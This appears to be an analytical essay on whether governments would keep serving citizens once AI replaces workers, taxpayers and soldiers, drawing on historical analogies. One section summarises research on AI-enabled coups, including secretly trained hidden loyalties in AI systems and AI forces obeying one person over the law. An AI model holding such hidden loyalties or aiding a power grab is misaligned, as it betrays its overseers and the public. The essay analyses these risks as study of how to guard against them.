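An oil state can ignore its own taxpayers because it sells to foreigners, whose money comes mostly from economies where people work. A Japanese driver, for example, buys petrol with his wages. If AI replaced workers everywhere, states could not all live by selling to someone else's workers. Drago and Laine reply that the economy might not need ordinary customers. Governments, companies and very rich owners could trade energy, chips and robots with one another and use them for their own projects, such as settling Mars.

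Oil states still need people to drill wells, cook meals and guard palaces. They can hire foreigners for much of this work, but someone must agree to do it. AI and robots could eventually remove this need, including the need for soldiers and police.

Oil can run out or lose its value. Saudi Arabia's plan for this, Vision 2030, depends on getting more Saudis into private-sector jobs. Drago and Laine point out that the government has reformed its treatment of women at the same time. It let women drive in 2018, and many more of them now have jobs. But it also jailed some of the women who had campaigned for the right to drive, so women gained freedom by becoming more useful, but not political power. A state that lived on AI would have less reason to make even this kind of reform, because AI keeps improving and, once it could do most jobs better than people, there would be few jobs for people to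 move into.

These differences make AI look more dangerous than oil, but another might make it less so. Oil lies under a state's own territory, and Andersen and Ross found that it harmed democracy only after governments had gained control of the profits. Private companies own most advanced AI, and they can move profits between countries much more easily than an oil company can move a well. A government that could not collect this money would be short of funds, unlike a rich and independent rentier state, and would have to bargain with a few companies, much as Charles I had to bargain with landowners. That might limit the ruler's power, but most citizens would have no part in the bargain.

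### Taxing AI instead of work

Irwin and colleagues want governments to collect some of the money through a "token tax". Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and AI companies usually charge business customers by the token. If the tax were 10%, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold. The tax would go to the country where the customer used the AI, so countries without their own AI companies would benefit too.

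Data-centre operators would check companies' reported token counts against their own records to stop under-reporting. If that failed, the government would tax a typical amount of use, as Norway does when it taxes oil at standard prices. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues admit that researchers do not yet know how to do either of the simpler checks reliably, so for now the tax would require the most intrusive one. A company could also avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own computers. To deal with this, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, which would be a large undertaking.

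A more basic problem with the proposal is that the tax would apply only to final consumers, while AI replaces workers mainly inside businesses. Businesses that use AI to produce something else would be exempt, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurance company that replaced its claims staff with AI would stop paying payroll taxes for them and would owe no token tax. Many countries already charge value-added tax on digital services sold to their residents, so a tax on consumers' tokens might achieve little that a higher rate of that tax could not.

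A tax on tokens would also have to be very large to replace taxes on work, which raise around 17% of national income in the average OECD country. At a rate of 10%, people would have to spend 1.7 times the entire national income on tokens to raise as much. Irwin and colleagues use 10% only as an example, but even at 50% people would have to spend about a third of national income on tokens. The price of tokens may also keep falling, and because the proposed tax is a percentage of that price, it would then raise less per token. Irwin and colleagues prefer their tax to one on computing because they think it would raise the same amount for the same text even if the model became more efficient, but that would require a fixed charge per token.

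They also discuss whether the tax would discourage innovation and whether the United States would retaliate, as it threatened to when European countries taxed its technology companies. They suggest starting the tax only when AI profits become very large, and having groups of countries introduce it together. These answers are reasonable, but waiting for very large profits conflicts with their advice to pass the law before governments lose their reason to look after citizens.

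Even a well-designed tax on AI would replace only the money that workers now provide. A government funded by it could afford schools and pensions, but citizens could no longer threaten its income by refusing to work. Because the token tax falls on consumers, it would give the government some reason to care whether people had money to spend. That reason would be weak if the money came from the government. If the government gave someone $100 and she spent $20 of it on AI services, a 10% tax would return $2.

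## Soldiers, police and officials: who carries out a ruler's orders

Even a government with plenty of money needs people to carry out its orders. On 3 December 2024, South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag members out before they could vote against him. The soldiers moved slowly and mostly avoided using force. Within hours, 190 members had reached the chamber and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

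Kulveit and colleagues describe two checks that human forces place on a government. Soldiers and police can refuse an order, individually or as a whole unit. They also come from the population they police, so a government that treats that population badly enough risks a coup by its own forces, or may find that they stand aside while someone else overthrows it. This second check can restrain a ruler for years without anyone disobeying him, because a policy such as doubling the price of bread would also hurt his soldiers' parents.

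Neither check is very strong. Soldiers have obeyed terrible orders throughout history, and the second check protects only the groups that supply the recruits. A ruler can send men from one province to put down a revolt in another.

### Leipzig and Beijing

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany to demand reform. The authorities had assembled some 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. Some militiamen had not turned up. That afternoon the conductor Kurt Masur and five other local figures, three of them Communist Party officials, broadcast an appeal for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, who was running the party in the city, telephoned Berlin for instructions and got no clear answer. He told the forces to hold back unless the crowd attacked them. The marches grew, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened.

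Four months earlier, soldiers in Beijing had fired on protesters who were also demanding reform. In May, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, had refused to lead his troops into the city. His superiors replaced him, and a military court later sent him to prison for five years. When the first columns arrived on 20 May, crowds surrounded the trucks and the soldiers withdrew. China's leaders then spent two weeks bringing in perhaps 200,000 troops from many parts of the country. On the night of 3 June, those troops shot their way to Tiananmen Square, killing hundreds of people and possibly thousands. Xu's old army, under other officers, did some of the worst shooting.

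Xu's refusal was brave, but his superiors could replace him like a single docker who walks out, because they had other generals and time to use them. Hackenberg had to decide within an hour, and his superiors were too divided to overrule him. Nobody in Berlin gave a clear order to shoot, so Leipzig was not a mutiny, but it shows how much can depend on a mid-level official who does not want to be responsible for a massacre.

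### How often protest succeeds

The American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to turnout, because far more people will join a march than a guerrilla army, and a large crowd is more likely to include people the soldiers know. Soldiers also have less reason to fear an unarmed crowd. Nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when some of the security forces changed sides or stopped obeying.

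Defection may not have caused these victories. Soldiers may abandon a government because they see it is about to fall, and people may choose peaceful methods where they already expect the police to be restrained. Chenoweth has found that only about a third of the nonviolent campaigns begun in the 2010s succeeded, although researchers disagree about whether protest itself has become less effective. Still, it is hard to think of a peaceful uprising that won while the army and police remained willing to keep shooting protesters.

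### What automated forces would change

Unlike soldiers and police, armed drones have no relatives in the crowds they confront. If machines did the work of soldiers and police, a ruler could mistreat the whole population without angering the forces that protected him. If AI also let him stop unrest before a crowd formed, as Kulveit and colleagues think it might, nobody would have to decide whether to shoot, as somebody did in Leipzig.

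Automated forces could still refuse orders if someone had designed them to, but they would refuse in a different way. Suppose a ruler orders 100 human commanders to attack a crowd, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one refuses is 99.4%:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

Suppose a ruler orders 100 military units to attack, and each unit's commander has a 5% chance of refusing. If one commander refuses, others may follow his example. If 100 copies of one AI system command the units instead, they will probably all reach the same decision. If they do, and the chance of refusal is still 5%, there is a 95% chance that every unit attacks.

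The same uniformity could protect people. Engineers might train an AI to refuse unlawful orders so reliably that no general could bribe or frighten it into obeying. Nobody can make an army of conscripts that reliable. But whoever controlled the training would decide, perhaps years in advance, which orders the forces would refuse, and a ruler who controlled it would have strong reason not to train them to refuse unlawful ones.

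### The mamluks

Rulers tried to stop depending on their subjects long before they had machines. From the ninth century, many Muslim rulers bought boys from outside the Islamic world, at first mostly Turks from the Central Asian steppes, and raised them as soldiers. These soldiers were called mamluks, from an Arabic word meaning "owned". The boys converted to Islam, trained for years in barracks and were then usually freed. They had no family or land in the country they served, and they owed their careers to the man who had bought them. In Egypt their sons could not normally join the corps, so rulers kept buying boys abroad and the army never merged with the population.

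According to Broadstreet, a blog about historical political economy, the kingdoms that followed the western Roman Empire raised too little tax to pay for armies. Their kings gave land to local lords in return for soldiers, and so had to keep the lords reasonably content.

Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compare how long Christian kings and Muslim sultans stayed on the throne. In the eighth century their reigns were about equally long. Sometime in the tenth century, the kings began to last longer, and the gap widened. Blaydes and Chaney argue that kings who needed their lords had to accept limits on their power, which made the lords less inclined to overthrow them. A sultan with a mamluk army had little need to bargain with local notables, so no comparable limits developed. They suggest this may be why the Glorious Revolution, which established Parliament's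 power over the king in 1688–89, happened in England and not in Egypt.

The difference in reigns is clearer than its cause, partly because the two regions also had different rules of succession. A sultan might leave many sons by several women, each with a claim to the throne, while European kingdoms increasingly gave everything to the eldest son. Feudal bargaining also did little for peasants, since kings made concessions to men with horses and armour.

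In the 1240s Sultan as-Salih of Egypt built up a large corps of mamluks, but even they did not always obey him. In 1249 he ordered the murder of his brother. Most of the mamluks he asked refused, but four agreed and carried it out.

He died later that year, while a French crusade was invading Egypt. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, governed until his son Turanshah could take over. According to LibreTexts' *The Mamluk Sultanate*, Turanshah had never really had his father's trust, and a group of his father's mamluks murdered him. They put Shajar al-Durr on the throne but soon ruled Egypt themselves, and mamluks remained in power until the Ottoman conquest of 1517.

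They were no safer from one another. In 1260 Sultan Qutuz defeated a Mongol army at Ayn Jalut in Palestine, and some of his own commanders killed him on the way home. One of their grievances was that he had not given them the governorships he had promised. Only two of the first thirteen sultans of this period established themselves without rivals later deposing or killing them.

The mamluks, whom sultans had valued for having no local ties, also acquired interests of their own in the country. Sultans paid them with temporary, revocable grants of land, but *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (Blaydes, 2018) shows that land shifted away from these grants over time.

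Buying an army abroad freed the sultans from dependence on their subjects but made them dependent on the army. Most Egyptians gained nothing when the mamluks took over, because the new rulers needed their taxes but did not need them as soldiers. A ruler with automated forces would face a similar danger if the machines obeyed the company that built them or pursued aims of their own. But if the AI were reliably aligned with him, he would have the kind of army as-Salih had wanted, one that would never ask for governorships.

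### Mass armies, votes and taxes

By the early twentieth century, European governments depended on ordinary men to fight in armies larger than any earlier ruler could have fed. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) argue in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* that railways made this possible. Earlier armies lived largely off the land they marched through, and Napoleon's had to keep moving partly to avoid starving. Trains could supply millions of men in one place.

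They collected figures on army size for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, covering 443 cases of a country at war in a given year. Wartime armies averaged about 480,000 men in the nineteenth century and 2.8 million in the twentieth. The share of the population in the army rose by about two percentage points after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war. It fell by about as much after 1970, when cruise missiles became practical. The share did not clearly jump after the French Revolution of 1789, although many scholars credit the revolutionaries with inventing the mass army.

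In a more direct test, every additional 1,000 kilometres of railway was associated with 32,000 to 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. Onorato and colleagues cite research which found that governments expecting war tended to take over existing lines rather than build new ones, which makes it less likely that governments built the railways because they wanted large armies. They have no similar evidence about missiles, and the great powers fought few wars after 1970. Their results also change when they leave out both world wars.

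The bargaining argument implies that if governments needed millions of men to fight, the men should have got something in return. Alesina, Reich and Riboni modelled this exchange, and Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) reproduces their summary. In the model, elites who need a conscript army take less from the population, provide more public services and promote a shared national identity so that people are willing to fight.

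The idea that soldiers earn political rights dates back to at least the fifth century BC, when an anonymous Athenian who disliked democracy conceded that the poor had a fair claim to power because they rowed the city's warships. Onorato and his co-authors find that democracies put about 1.3 percentage points more of their population under arms in wartime than other great powers did. This fits the idea but does not show whether democracy or mass military service came first. They also date the introduction of universal conscription, which the rich could not legally avoid by paying a substitute. Comparing those dates with the dates when nearly all men could vote for a national parliament gives mixed results.

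| Country | Universal conscription | Nearly all men could vote |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1867–71 |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 |
| France | 1905 | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| Britain | 1916 | 1918 |

Italy and Britain explicitly tied the vote to military service. Italy's 1912 law gave the vote to all men over 30 and to younger men who had done military service. Britain's 1918 law let servicemen vote at 19 rather than 21, and barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years. But Japan and Russia conscripted men for about half a century before letting nearly all of them vote, and Frenchmen had the vote long before the rich had to serve beside them. Many women gained the vote around the end of the First World War although they were not liable for conscription. The need for soldiers seems to have strengthened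 the case for reform, especially during a major war, but not to have been enough to bring it about.

The connection with taxes on the rich may be closer. Scheve and Stasavage have found that countries which fought the mass wars of the twentieth century shifted towards more progressive taxes, which take a larger share from people with higher incomes. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Governments at war needed money, but they could have raised more of it by taxing everyday goods such as bread and beer. Campaigners argued that a state that could conscript poor men to fight could also take wealth from the rich.

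The period after governments came to need fewer soldiers is more relevant to AI. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Top tax rates in both countries fell sharply in the 1980s, as one might expect if the wars had justified them, although governments had other reasons for cutting them. But neither country took away men's right to vote when it stopped needing them as soldiers. That right has outlasted the mass army by half a century, though both governments still needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and volunteer for the army. Carvalho expects AI and robots to go further and end the connection between a country's population and its military power.

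### Seizing power with AI

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs other people's help. In a 2025 report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argued that advanced AI could remove this need, and that a coup could then succeed even in an established democracy.

They describe three ways in which this could happen. First, a head of government might replace officers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally rather than to the law. Yoon's order would then have gone to machines that obeyed without delay. Second, someone at an AI company might secretly train its systems to be loyal to that person. Once the army and the civil service had adopted those systems, he could use them to take over, much as the mamluks used their place in the palace. The hidden loyalty might also spread to later versions if the company used its current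 AI to build them. Third, a small group might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, which would be like employing an enormous staff of brilliant people who never leaked anything.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers design AI to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders inspect it for hidden loyalties, and that no small group has sole use of the most capable systems. They also want militaries to require AI to obey the law as well as the chain of command.

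Their argument shows how a coup could happen, not how likely one is. Each route requires AI much more capable than any an army would sensibly trust today, and the first requires legislators, judges and generals to let one person control that AI. Competing AI companies might also expose or obstruct one another. The plotters would take a large risk, because they would have to give the AI real power and rely on it to give that power back. If they misjudged its loyalties, they might leave nobody in control, and they would already have removed the people who could have stopped the AI.

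### Officials who use their judgement

Rulers depend on clerks as well as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people apply the law at every level, using their own judgement. A tax inspector can give a widow another month to pay. An official who thinks an instruction is illegal can ask for it in writing, delay it or tell a journalist. Officials also take bribes and favour their friends, so replacing them with AI could make government fairer in many ordinary cases. Governments would also have a less creditable reason to replace them, which is that a well-controlled AI would not build a following or object on grounds of conscience.

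From 2015, Australia's government used a computer system to do much of one such task, finding people who had been overpaid welfare. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, so someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have cheated. Previously, staff had usually checked such cases with employers. The government wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people before it abandoned the method in 2019 and promised refunds. These mistakes required neither AI nor bad intentions. The government stopped because people could still complain, sue and get journalists interested.

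Kulveit and his co-authors worry that this kind of correction would become harder if AI also drafted and interpreted the laws and helped to judge cases. The rules might become too complicated for people to follow, and anyone trying to check a decision might have to rely on another AI.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Armies still depended on people in late 2026. By many estimates, drones had caused most of the casualties in recent years of the war between Russia and Ukraine, but people flew nearly all of them. Some drones could steer themselves over the last few hundred metres, but only after a pilot had chosen the target. Wheeled robots carried supplies and wounded men, and in July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had used only drones and robots to capture Russian soldiers. Yet both countries still struggled to find enough infantry, and every drone unit needed pilots, mechanics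 and drivers, all of whom could have refused to work.

Machines had taken over much more of the surveillance in policing than of the arrests. Cameras could pick a wanted person out of a crowd in seconds, but an officer still had to go and find him. Civil services had used computers to calculate taxes and benefits for decades, and many officials now drafted letters and summarised files with AI. But governments in OECD countries still employed nearly a fifth of all workers, counting teachers and nurses as well as clerks.

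The checks on a ruler could weaken well before machines replaced all these people. If he needs 10,000 men to clear a square, he has to take ordinary recruits, and many of them will have friends on the other side. If cameras and drones reduce that to 200, he can choose men he knows, pay them very well and house their families inside the palace walls. When As-Salih wanted his brother killed, his corps of mamluks objected, but he needed only four men who were willing.

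## Peoples whose land was wanted and whose labour was not

Rulers wanted something from workers, taxpayers and soldiers, but colonists wanted little from many indigenous peoples except their land. Carvalho argues that the closest precedent for the worst outcome of AI is what colonialism did to indigenous societies, and that earlier waves of automation may be a poorer guide.

He is thinking mainly of how these societies lost their skills. Colonial governments took land and children, and attacked religious ceremonies, hunting, fishing and traditional forms of government. Young people lost the adults they would have learned from. Many communities could then neither keep up their old way of life nor find a place in the new economy, and problems such as addiction followed.

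Carvalho thinks AI could start a similar decline without anyone intending it. Suppose an AI program improves from beating half of all programmers to beating 85%. A school student who hears about this may decide not to learn programming. If many students do the same, the program might beat 95% of the next generation without improving further. Companies would then use it more, and even fewer people would learn. Because people also pick up skills from their parents, neighbours and colleagues, the decline could spread to those who had meant to keep learning.

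The comparison is loose, because colonial governments removed children by force, whereas nobody would stop the student from learning to program, and AI might even teach her. Carvalho's account is also better at explaining how people could lose their abilities than why anyone powerful would harm them. The colonists' desire for land is more relevant to the second question.

### Colonies that wanted land and colonies that wanted workers

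In some colonies, such as British India, a small number of colonists lived off the work of a large local population. In others, such as Australia, settlers came to stay and wanted the land for themselves. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), the Australian historian Patrick Wolfe argued that these settlers had no reason to preserve the local people as workers and a strong reason to remove them, which he called a "logic of elimination". Settlers might kill people, drive them off their land, or raise their children as Europeans so that nobody remained to claim it.

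Davies (2023), in *The World Turned Outside In*, quotes an earlier book in which Wolfe wrote that in such an economy "it is not the colonist but the native who is superfluous". Settlers who did not use indigenous labour lost nothing if indigenous people refused to work. Wolfe concluded that indigenous people could resist only through ideology, for example by disputing the settlers' right to rule them. Davies thinks Wolfe concluded this too quickly, and people whose work nobody wants can indeed still fight.

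Davies also objects that Wolfe's followers came to treat elimination as the settlers' basic aim, when it was a consequence of wanting land. An AI system that needed land for power stations would likewise have a reason to move the people living there, even if it was not hostile to them. Davies adds that the theory, which began with Australia, does not fit even Australia well. In the north, for example, cattle stations depended on Aboriginal stockmen until the 1960s.

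### Tasmania

Britain began to colonise Tasmania in 1803. For more than a decade the island had only a few thousand poorly equipped colonists, and Aboriginal people still controlled most of it. According to SBS's *Is Tasmania's Black War a tragic case of lest we remember?*, the two sides rarely fought until after Napoleon's defeat. The number of colonists then rose from about 2,000 in 1817 to 12,600 in 1824, and they put sheep on the grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted. Britain sent convicts to do the work, so the settlers had little use for Aboriginal labour.

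From the mid-1820s to 1832, colonists and Aboriginal Tasmanians fought the Black War, which killed more than 200 colonists and an estimated 600 to 900 Aboriginal people. In 1830 the governor sent about 2,000 men in a line across the settled districts to drive out the remaining Aboriginal people. The men captured only two. Most of the survivors later surrendered to George Augustus Robinson, a builder whom the government had employed to negotiate with them, and the government exiled them to Flinders Island. Taylor's *Genocide in Van Diemen's Land (Tasmania), 1803-1876* estimates that the Aboriginal population fell from an original 6,000 to just over 100 by 1835. Other estimates of the original population range from 3,000 to 10,000.

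Historians disagree about how much of this decline was due to killing. Ryan writes in *The long shadow of remembrance* that the war is among the best documented of Australia's frontier wars, but that people still argue over whether massacre was its defining feature. The encyclopedia article *Black War* reports her view that infectious disease did not take hold until the late 1820s, which would make settler violence the main cause of the earlier decline. Taylor thinks that disease may have had a considerable effect but that its extent is largely unknown. Even 900 deaths in the war would account for only about 15% of the fall from 6,000. Unrecorded killings, disease, hunger and the abduction of women must account for the rest, in unknown proportions.

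The exiles on Flinders Island had a doctor and could hunt and hold their ceremonies, and convicts did most of the work. Yet *Black War* reports that the number of exiles fell from about 220 in 1833 to 46 in 1847, largely because of respiratory disease. The government had stopped fighting them and was paying to keep them alive, but they were dying in the place it had sent them, and they had no power to make it take them home.

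In 1876 the British wrongly declared the Aboriginal Tasmanians extinct. Earlier in the century, seal hunters on nearby islands had abducted or bought Aboriginal women, partly for their skill at catching seals and seabirds. Many of today's Aboriginal Tasmanians are descended from these women. The hunters' need for them led to their captivity, but it also helps explain why they had descendants when most of the Aboriginal people who were exiled did not.

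### California

About 150,000 Indians lived in California when the United States invaded it in 1846, perhaps half as many as when Spain founded its first mission there in 1769. The missions relied on Indian labour, as did the ranches that replaced them. After the discovery of gold in 1848, the military governor estimated that Indians made up more than half of the roughly 4,000 people digging for it.

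Over the next four years, the number of non-Indians in California rose from about 14,000 to more than 200,000. Many of the new miners saw Indians as competitors and drove them away by force. Mining ruined salmon streams, and settlers' livestock ate the seeds and acorns that Indians had lived on. By 1870 only about 30,000 Indians were left. The historian Benjamin Madley counts between 9,492 and 16,094 killings from 1846 to 1873, many by militias that the state and federal governments paid for. The killings account for roughly 8 to 13% of the decline. Most of the others died of disease or hunger, often after settlers had forced them from their homes.

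Some Californians still wanted Indian workers. An 1850 law let settlers keep Indian children as unpaid servants and hire out adults arrested for vagrancy. Employers used Indian labour but could easily manage without any particular worker. The trade in children gave some settlers another reason to kill adults, since kidnappers sometimes killed parents in order to sell their children. So California does not fit neatly into either of Wolfe's categories.

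### Peru

The Spanish who conquered Peru in the 1530s wanted silver and needed people to mine it. In the 1570s the viceroy made communities across a wide area send about a seventh of their adult men each year to the mines, chiefly to Potosí in what is now Bolivia. The population collapsed even though the Spanish needed workers. The historian Noble David Cook estimates that the population of the area that is now Peru fell from about 9 million in 1520 to 600,000 in 1620. The 1520 figure is very uncertain, and the lowest estimates are about 4 million. Smallpox probably arrived before the Spanish army. Civil war and forced labour added to the losses, and mercury poisoned many miners.

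Forced labour also did lasting harm. The economist Melissa Dell, whose research Carvalho cites, found that households in districts that had sent men to the mines consume about 25% less today than those in similar districts nearby.

| Place | Period | Population | Total fall | Average fall per year | Reliance on local labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmania | 1803–1835 | 6,000 to about 100 | 98% | 12% | Very little |
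| California | 1846–1870 | 150,000 to 30,000 | 80% | 6.5% | Some |
| Peru | 1520–1620 | 9 million to 600,000 | 93% | 2.7% | Heavy |

Total losses were not lower where labour was needed, since Peru lost a larger share of its people than California. Yearly losses were lower, but three places are too few to prove anything, and the periods are not really comparable. Peru's average covers a century, during which the population fell much faster in epidemics.

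Population density further complicates the comparison. Tasmania had about one person for every 11 square kilometres, while Peru had about seven people per square kilometre. Dense farming populations gave colonists workers to exploit and were harder to drive out, so density affected both whether colonists relied on local labour and how many people survived. If Tasmania had lost 93% of its people, as Peru did, about 400 would have remained. Peru still had 600,000, enough to maintain their villages and languages through later epidemics.

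The need for labour probably mattered more after the epidemics. Spain's kings lived partly on taxes that Andean villages paid in silver, goods and work, so they had a reason to recognise village land and let villages sue settlers who took it. Several million people in Peru still speak Quechua, the main language of the Inca empire. None of Tasmania's original languages survived, although Aboriginal people have built a new one from words colonists wrote down.

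### The Scottish Highlands before and after kelp

In the Scottish Highlands, landlords' need for their tenants' labour rose and then collapsed within a lifetime. From the late eighteenth century, tenants on the west coast and islands gathered seaweed and burned it to make kelp, an ash used in soap and glass. War with France kept out a cheaper Spanish alternative, and by about 1810 the price had reached some £20 a ton, of which the tenants received only £2 or £3. Landlords gave them plots too small to support them, so that they would have to make kelp as well as farm.

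Many Highlanders preferred to leave for North America. Their landlords lobbied for the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803, which limited how many people a ship could carry and required it to provide more food. The law made voyages safer, but it also more than doubled the fare to Canada, which many landlords wanted.

The price of kelp fell after the war, then collapsed in the 1820s when Britain cut its taxes on salt and foreign alkali. By the early 1830s a ton fetched less than £5. Landlords who had tried to keep their tenants now asked Parliament to help pay for the tenants to emigrate. In 1826 the landlord of Rum shipped about 300 people, nearly everyone on the island, to Nova Scotia and let the land for sheep. When potato blight struck in 1846, the government, charities and some landlords gave enough food to prevent mass starvation, but landlords then evicted thousands more. John Gordon of Cluny,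 one of the richest men in Scotland, sent well over 2,000 people from his islands to Canada, some of them by force.

The end of kelp was one of several causes. Landlords inland had been replacing people with sheep since the eighteenth century, often moving the people to the coast. Several of the old families went bankrupt and sold their estates to outsiders, such as Gordon, who had fewer ties to the tenants. But the other causes do not easily explain why landlords who had opposed emigration in 1803 were asking for it in the 1820s.

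Tenants had also been poor and unfree in the kelp years, when landlords needed their labour and made it hard for them to leave. Once landlords no longer needed that labour, they made it hard for tenants to stay.

Highland tenants later won strong legal rights, although their landlords needed them no more than before. In the 1880s many refused to pay rent and occupied land they had lost to sheep farms. The government sent marines to Skye but also held an inquiry. A reform in 1884 gave many tenants the vote, and they elected several of their own members of parliament the next year. In 1886 Parliament gave them security against eviction and set up a commission that could cut their rents, but by then most of the people landlords had cleared were dead or overseas.

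### Rural people whom employers do not need

Displaced Highlanders could look for work in Glasgow's factories or for land in Canada, which settlers had often taken from someone else. *To Make Live or Let Die?* (Li, 2009) considers people who have neither choice. Li argues that many rural people in Asia have lost their land while few new factory jobs have appeared. She thinks they are not even a reserve of labour, a term economists sometimes use for the unemployed, whom employers may need later and whose presence keeps wages down.

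*Surplus Populations* describes highlanders on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi who had lost their land. New factories in China did not help them, because they could not move there. The paper criticises the World Bank for assuming that people who leave farming will eventually find work in their own country's factories. *Surplus to Extraction* (Wiegink and Kronenburg García, 2022) notes that mining and similar projects in Mozambique take people's land but employ few of them.

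Li asks who would keep these people alive, and why, if employers do not need them. Letting them die rarely involves killing them, because a government can close a clinic or cut a food subsidy, and more people will die young without anyone having ordered it.

Li argues that a government protects people it does not need when others have organised to make it do so. She contrasts India with Indonesia. In 2001 Indian campaigners asked the Supreme Court to recognise a right to food. The court ordered states to improve their food programmes, including by giving schoolchildren cooked lunches. In 2005 Parliament promised every rural household up to 100 days of paid work a year. Indonesia once had a large left-wing movement that organised poor farmers, but in 1965 and 1966 the army and its allies destroyed it, killing at least 500,000 people. In Li's view, this left people who lost their land with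 little protection.

India's programmes are good evidence that people with little economic value can still win help in a democracy. But Indonesian children are less likely to die young than Indian children, partly because Indonesia is richer, and its governments have added cash payments and health insurance for the poor since the late 1990s. Political organisation is therefore only part of the explanation. Politicians also needed the votes of India's poor, even though employers could do without their labour.

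### How humanity's position would differ

Much of what killed indigenous peoples was disease that colonists brought, often unintentionally, and to which indigenous peoples had no immunity. This has no close equivalent in AI, which would not spread disease merely by arriving, though someone might use it to design a pathogen.

People would also start from a stronger position than Aboriginal Tasmanians did, who numbered a few thousand, had no say in Britain's laws and could not stop its ships from coming. There are more than eight billion people today, and they build the AI, own the power stations and write the laws under which companies use AI. If they lose this position, they will lose it within institutions they now control.

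But indigenous peoples had advantages that humanity might lack. Colonists often needed them as guides, traders or allies, especially when empires were competing for the same territory. In the early eighteenth century the Iroquois of what is now New York remained neutral between Britain and France, and both courted them with gifts. Indigenous people also knew how to live on their land without the colonists. If people came to depend on AI for food and power, they might not know how to live without it.

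The colonists were human too, and some married indigenous people, campaigned for them or felt ashamed of what their governments had done. These ties and sympathies saved few Tasmanians, but they helped later generations. If a few people controlled the AI, the rest of humanity could still appeal to their sympathy, as the indigenous people Wolfe described as superfluous had to appeal to the colonists. If AI needed no one, such an appeal would work only if the systems cared about people.

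Some indigenous peoples regained rights even as settlers came to need them less. In 1966 Aboriginal stockmen at Wave Hill in northern Australia went on strike over pay and conditions, and soon demanded their land back. When equal pay took effect two years later, many cattle stations dismissed their Aboriginal workers and began herding cattle with helicopters. In 1976 the Australian parliament passed a law that let Aboriginal people claim land in the Northern Territory, and they now own about half of the territory. Under the bargaining argument, we would expect them to have lost influence once their labour was no longer needed, but voters and politicians elsewhere in Australia had come to believe that taking the land was wrong. Many Aboriginal people in the territory are still poor, and those who lost their jobs did not necessarily gain from the land.

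### Cultures that flourish without much influence

Kulveit and colleagues use the indigenous peoples of North America as an example of relative cultural disempowerment. They argue that many of these cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever. Artists use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional work, digital media spread cultural knowledge, and different peoples have closer ties. Yet these cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human culture might similarly thrive while AI produces and shapes most of what people read and watch.

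The example is more convincing about art than about language, since many indigenous languages have few speakers left. These peoples have also partly recovered from a disaster, and humanity might not get that chance. Kulveit and his co-authors say that the AI version would not obviously be bad in itself, but that people would be much less able to steer their culture or resist harmful ideas.

A marginal culture also depends on the tolerance of lawmakers. In 1885 Canada banned the potlatch, a ceremony at which families on the Pacific coast gave away property to mark marriages, deaths and new titles. In 1921 officials arrested dozens of people at one potlatch, jailed about 20 of them and sent their masks to museums. Parliament dropped the ban in 1951, when the people it affected still could not vote in federal elections.

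## People supported without being needed: children, pensioners and displaced elites

In most rich countries, about half the population has no job. Some are looking for work or caring for relatives, but most are children, students or pensioners, and many of them live well. Something other than the need for their work must be protecting pensioners, because otherwise we would expect them to be as badly off as the evicted tenants of Rum. It might protect people from the effects of AI too.

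### Children who stopped working

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that what happened to children's work could happen to everyone's. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends by advertising jobs there, so they have a reason to be optimistic. They agree that full automation will probably make wages collapse, but they expect most people to be much richer anyway, with income from investments, rent and government payments.

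Barnett and colleagues write that poor farming families put children to work from about the age of five because they could not afford not to. Machines then made food and clothing much cheaper, families stopped depending on their children's wages, and children went to school instead. Barnett and colleagues think future laws may treat adults' work as today's laws treat child labour, as unnecessary or even inhumane.

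American figures fit this account. About a third of boys aged 10 to 15 and an eighth of girls were in the labour force in 1880, but only 6% of boys and 3% of girls were by 1930. Whaples, whose encyclopedia article on American child labour gives these figures, reports that most economic historians give laws little credit for the decline. Employment of 13-year-olds fell in states that set a minimum working age of 14, but it also fell among 13-year-olds whom the laws did not cover. Rising incomes seem to have mattered more, because they let parents manage without their children's wages.

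But parents' incomes rose partly because machines had made adults' work more valuable. AI that replaced workers would lower parents' wages. Children also grew up to become workers themselves. Whaples lists the high returns from education among the reasons for the decline in child labor, so a father who kept his son out of the mill might have been giving up a small wage for a larger one ten years later.

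Bandelj and Spiegel (2022), in *Pricing the priceless child 2.0*, call today's American child "useful-to-be". About 12% of children aged 9 to 12 reported doing paid work in a typical week in 1981, and almost none did by 2003. Meanwhile, parents and governments have spent more on children's education, which Bandelj and Spiegel interpret as an investment in their future earnings. If AI could do nearly all adult work, this reason for spending money on children would disappear.

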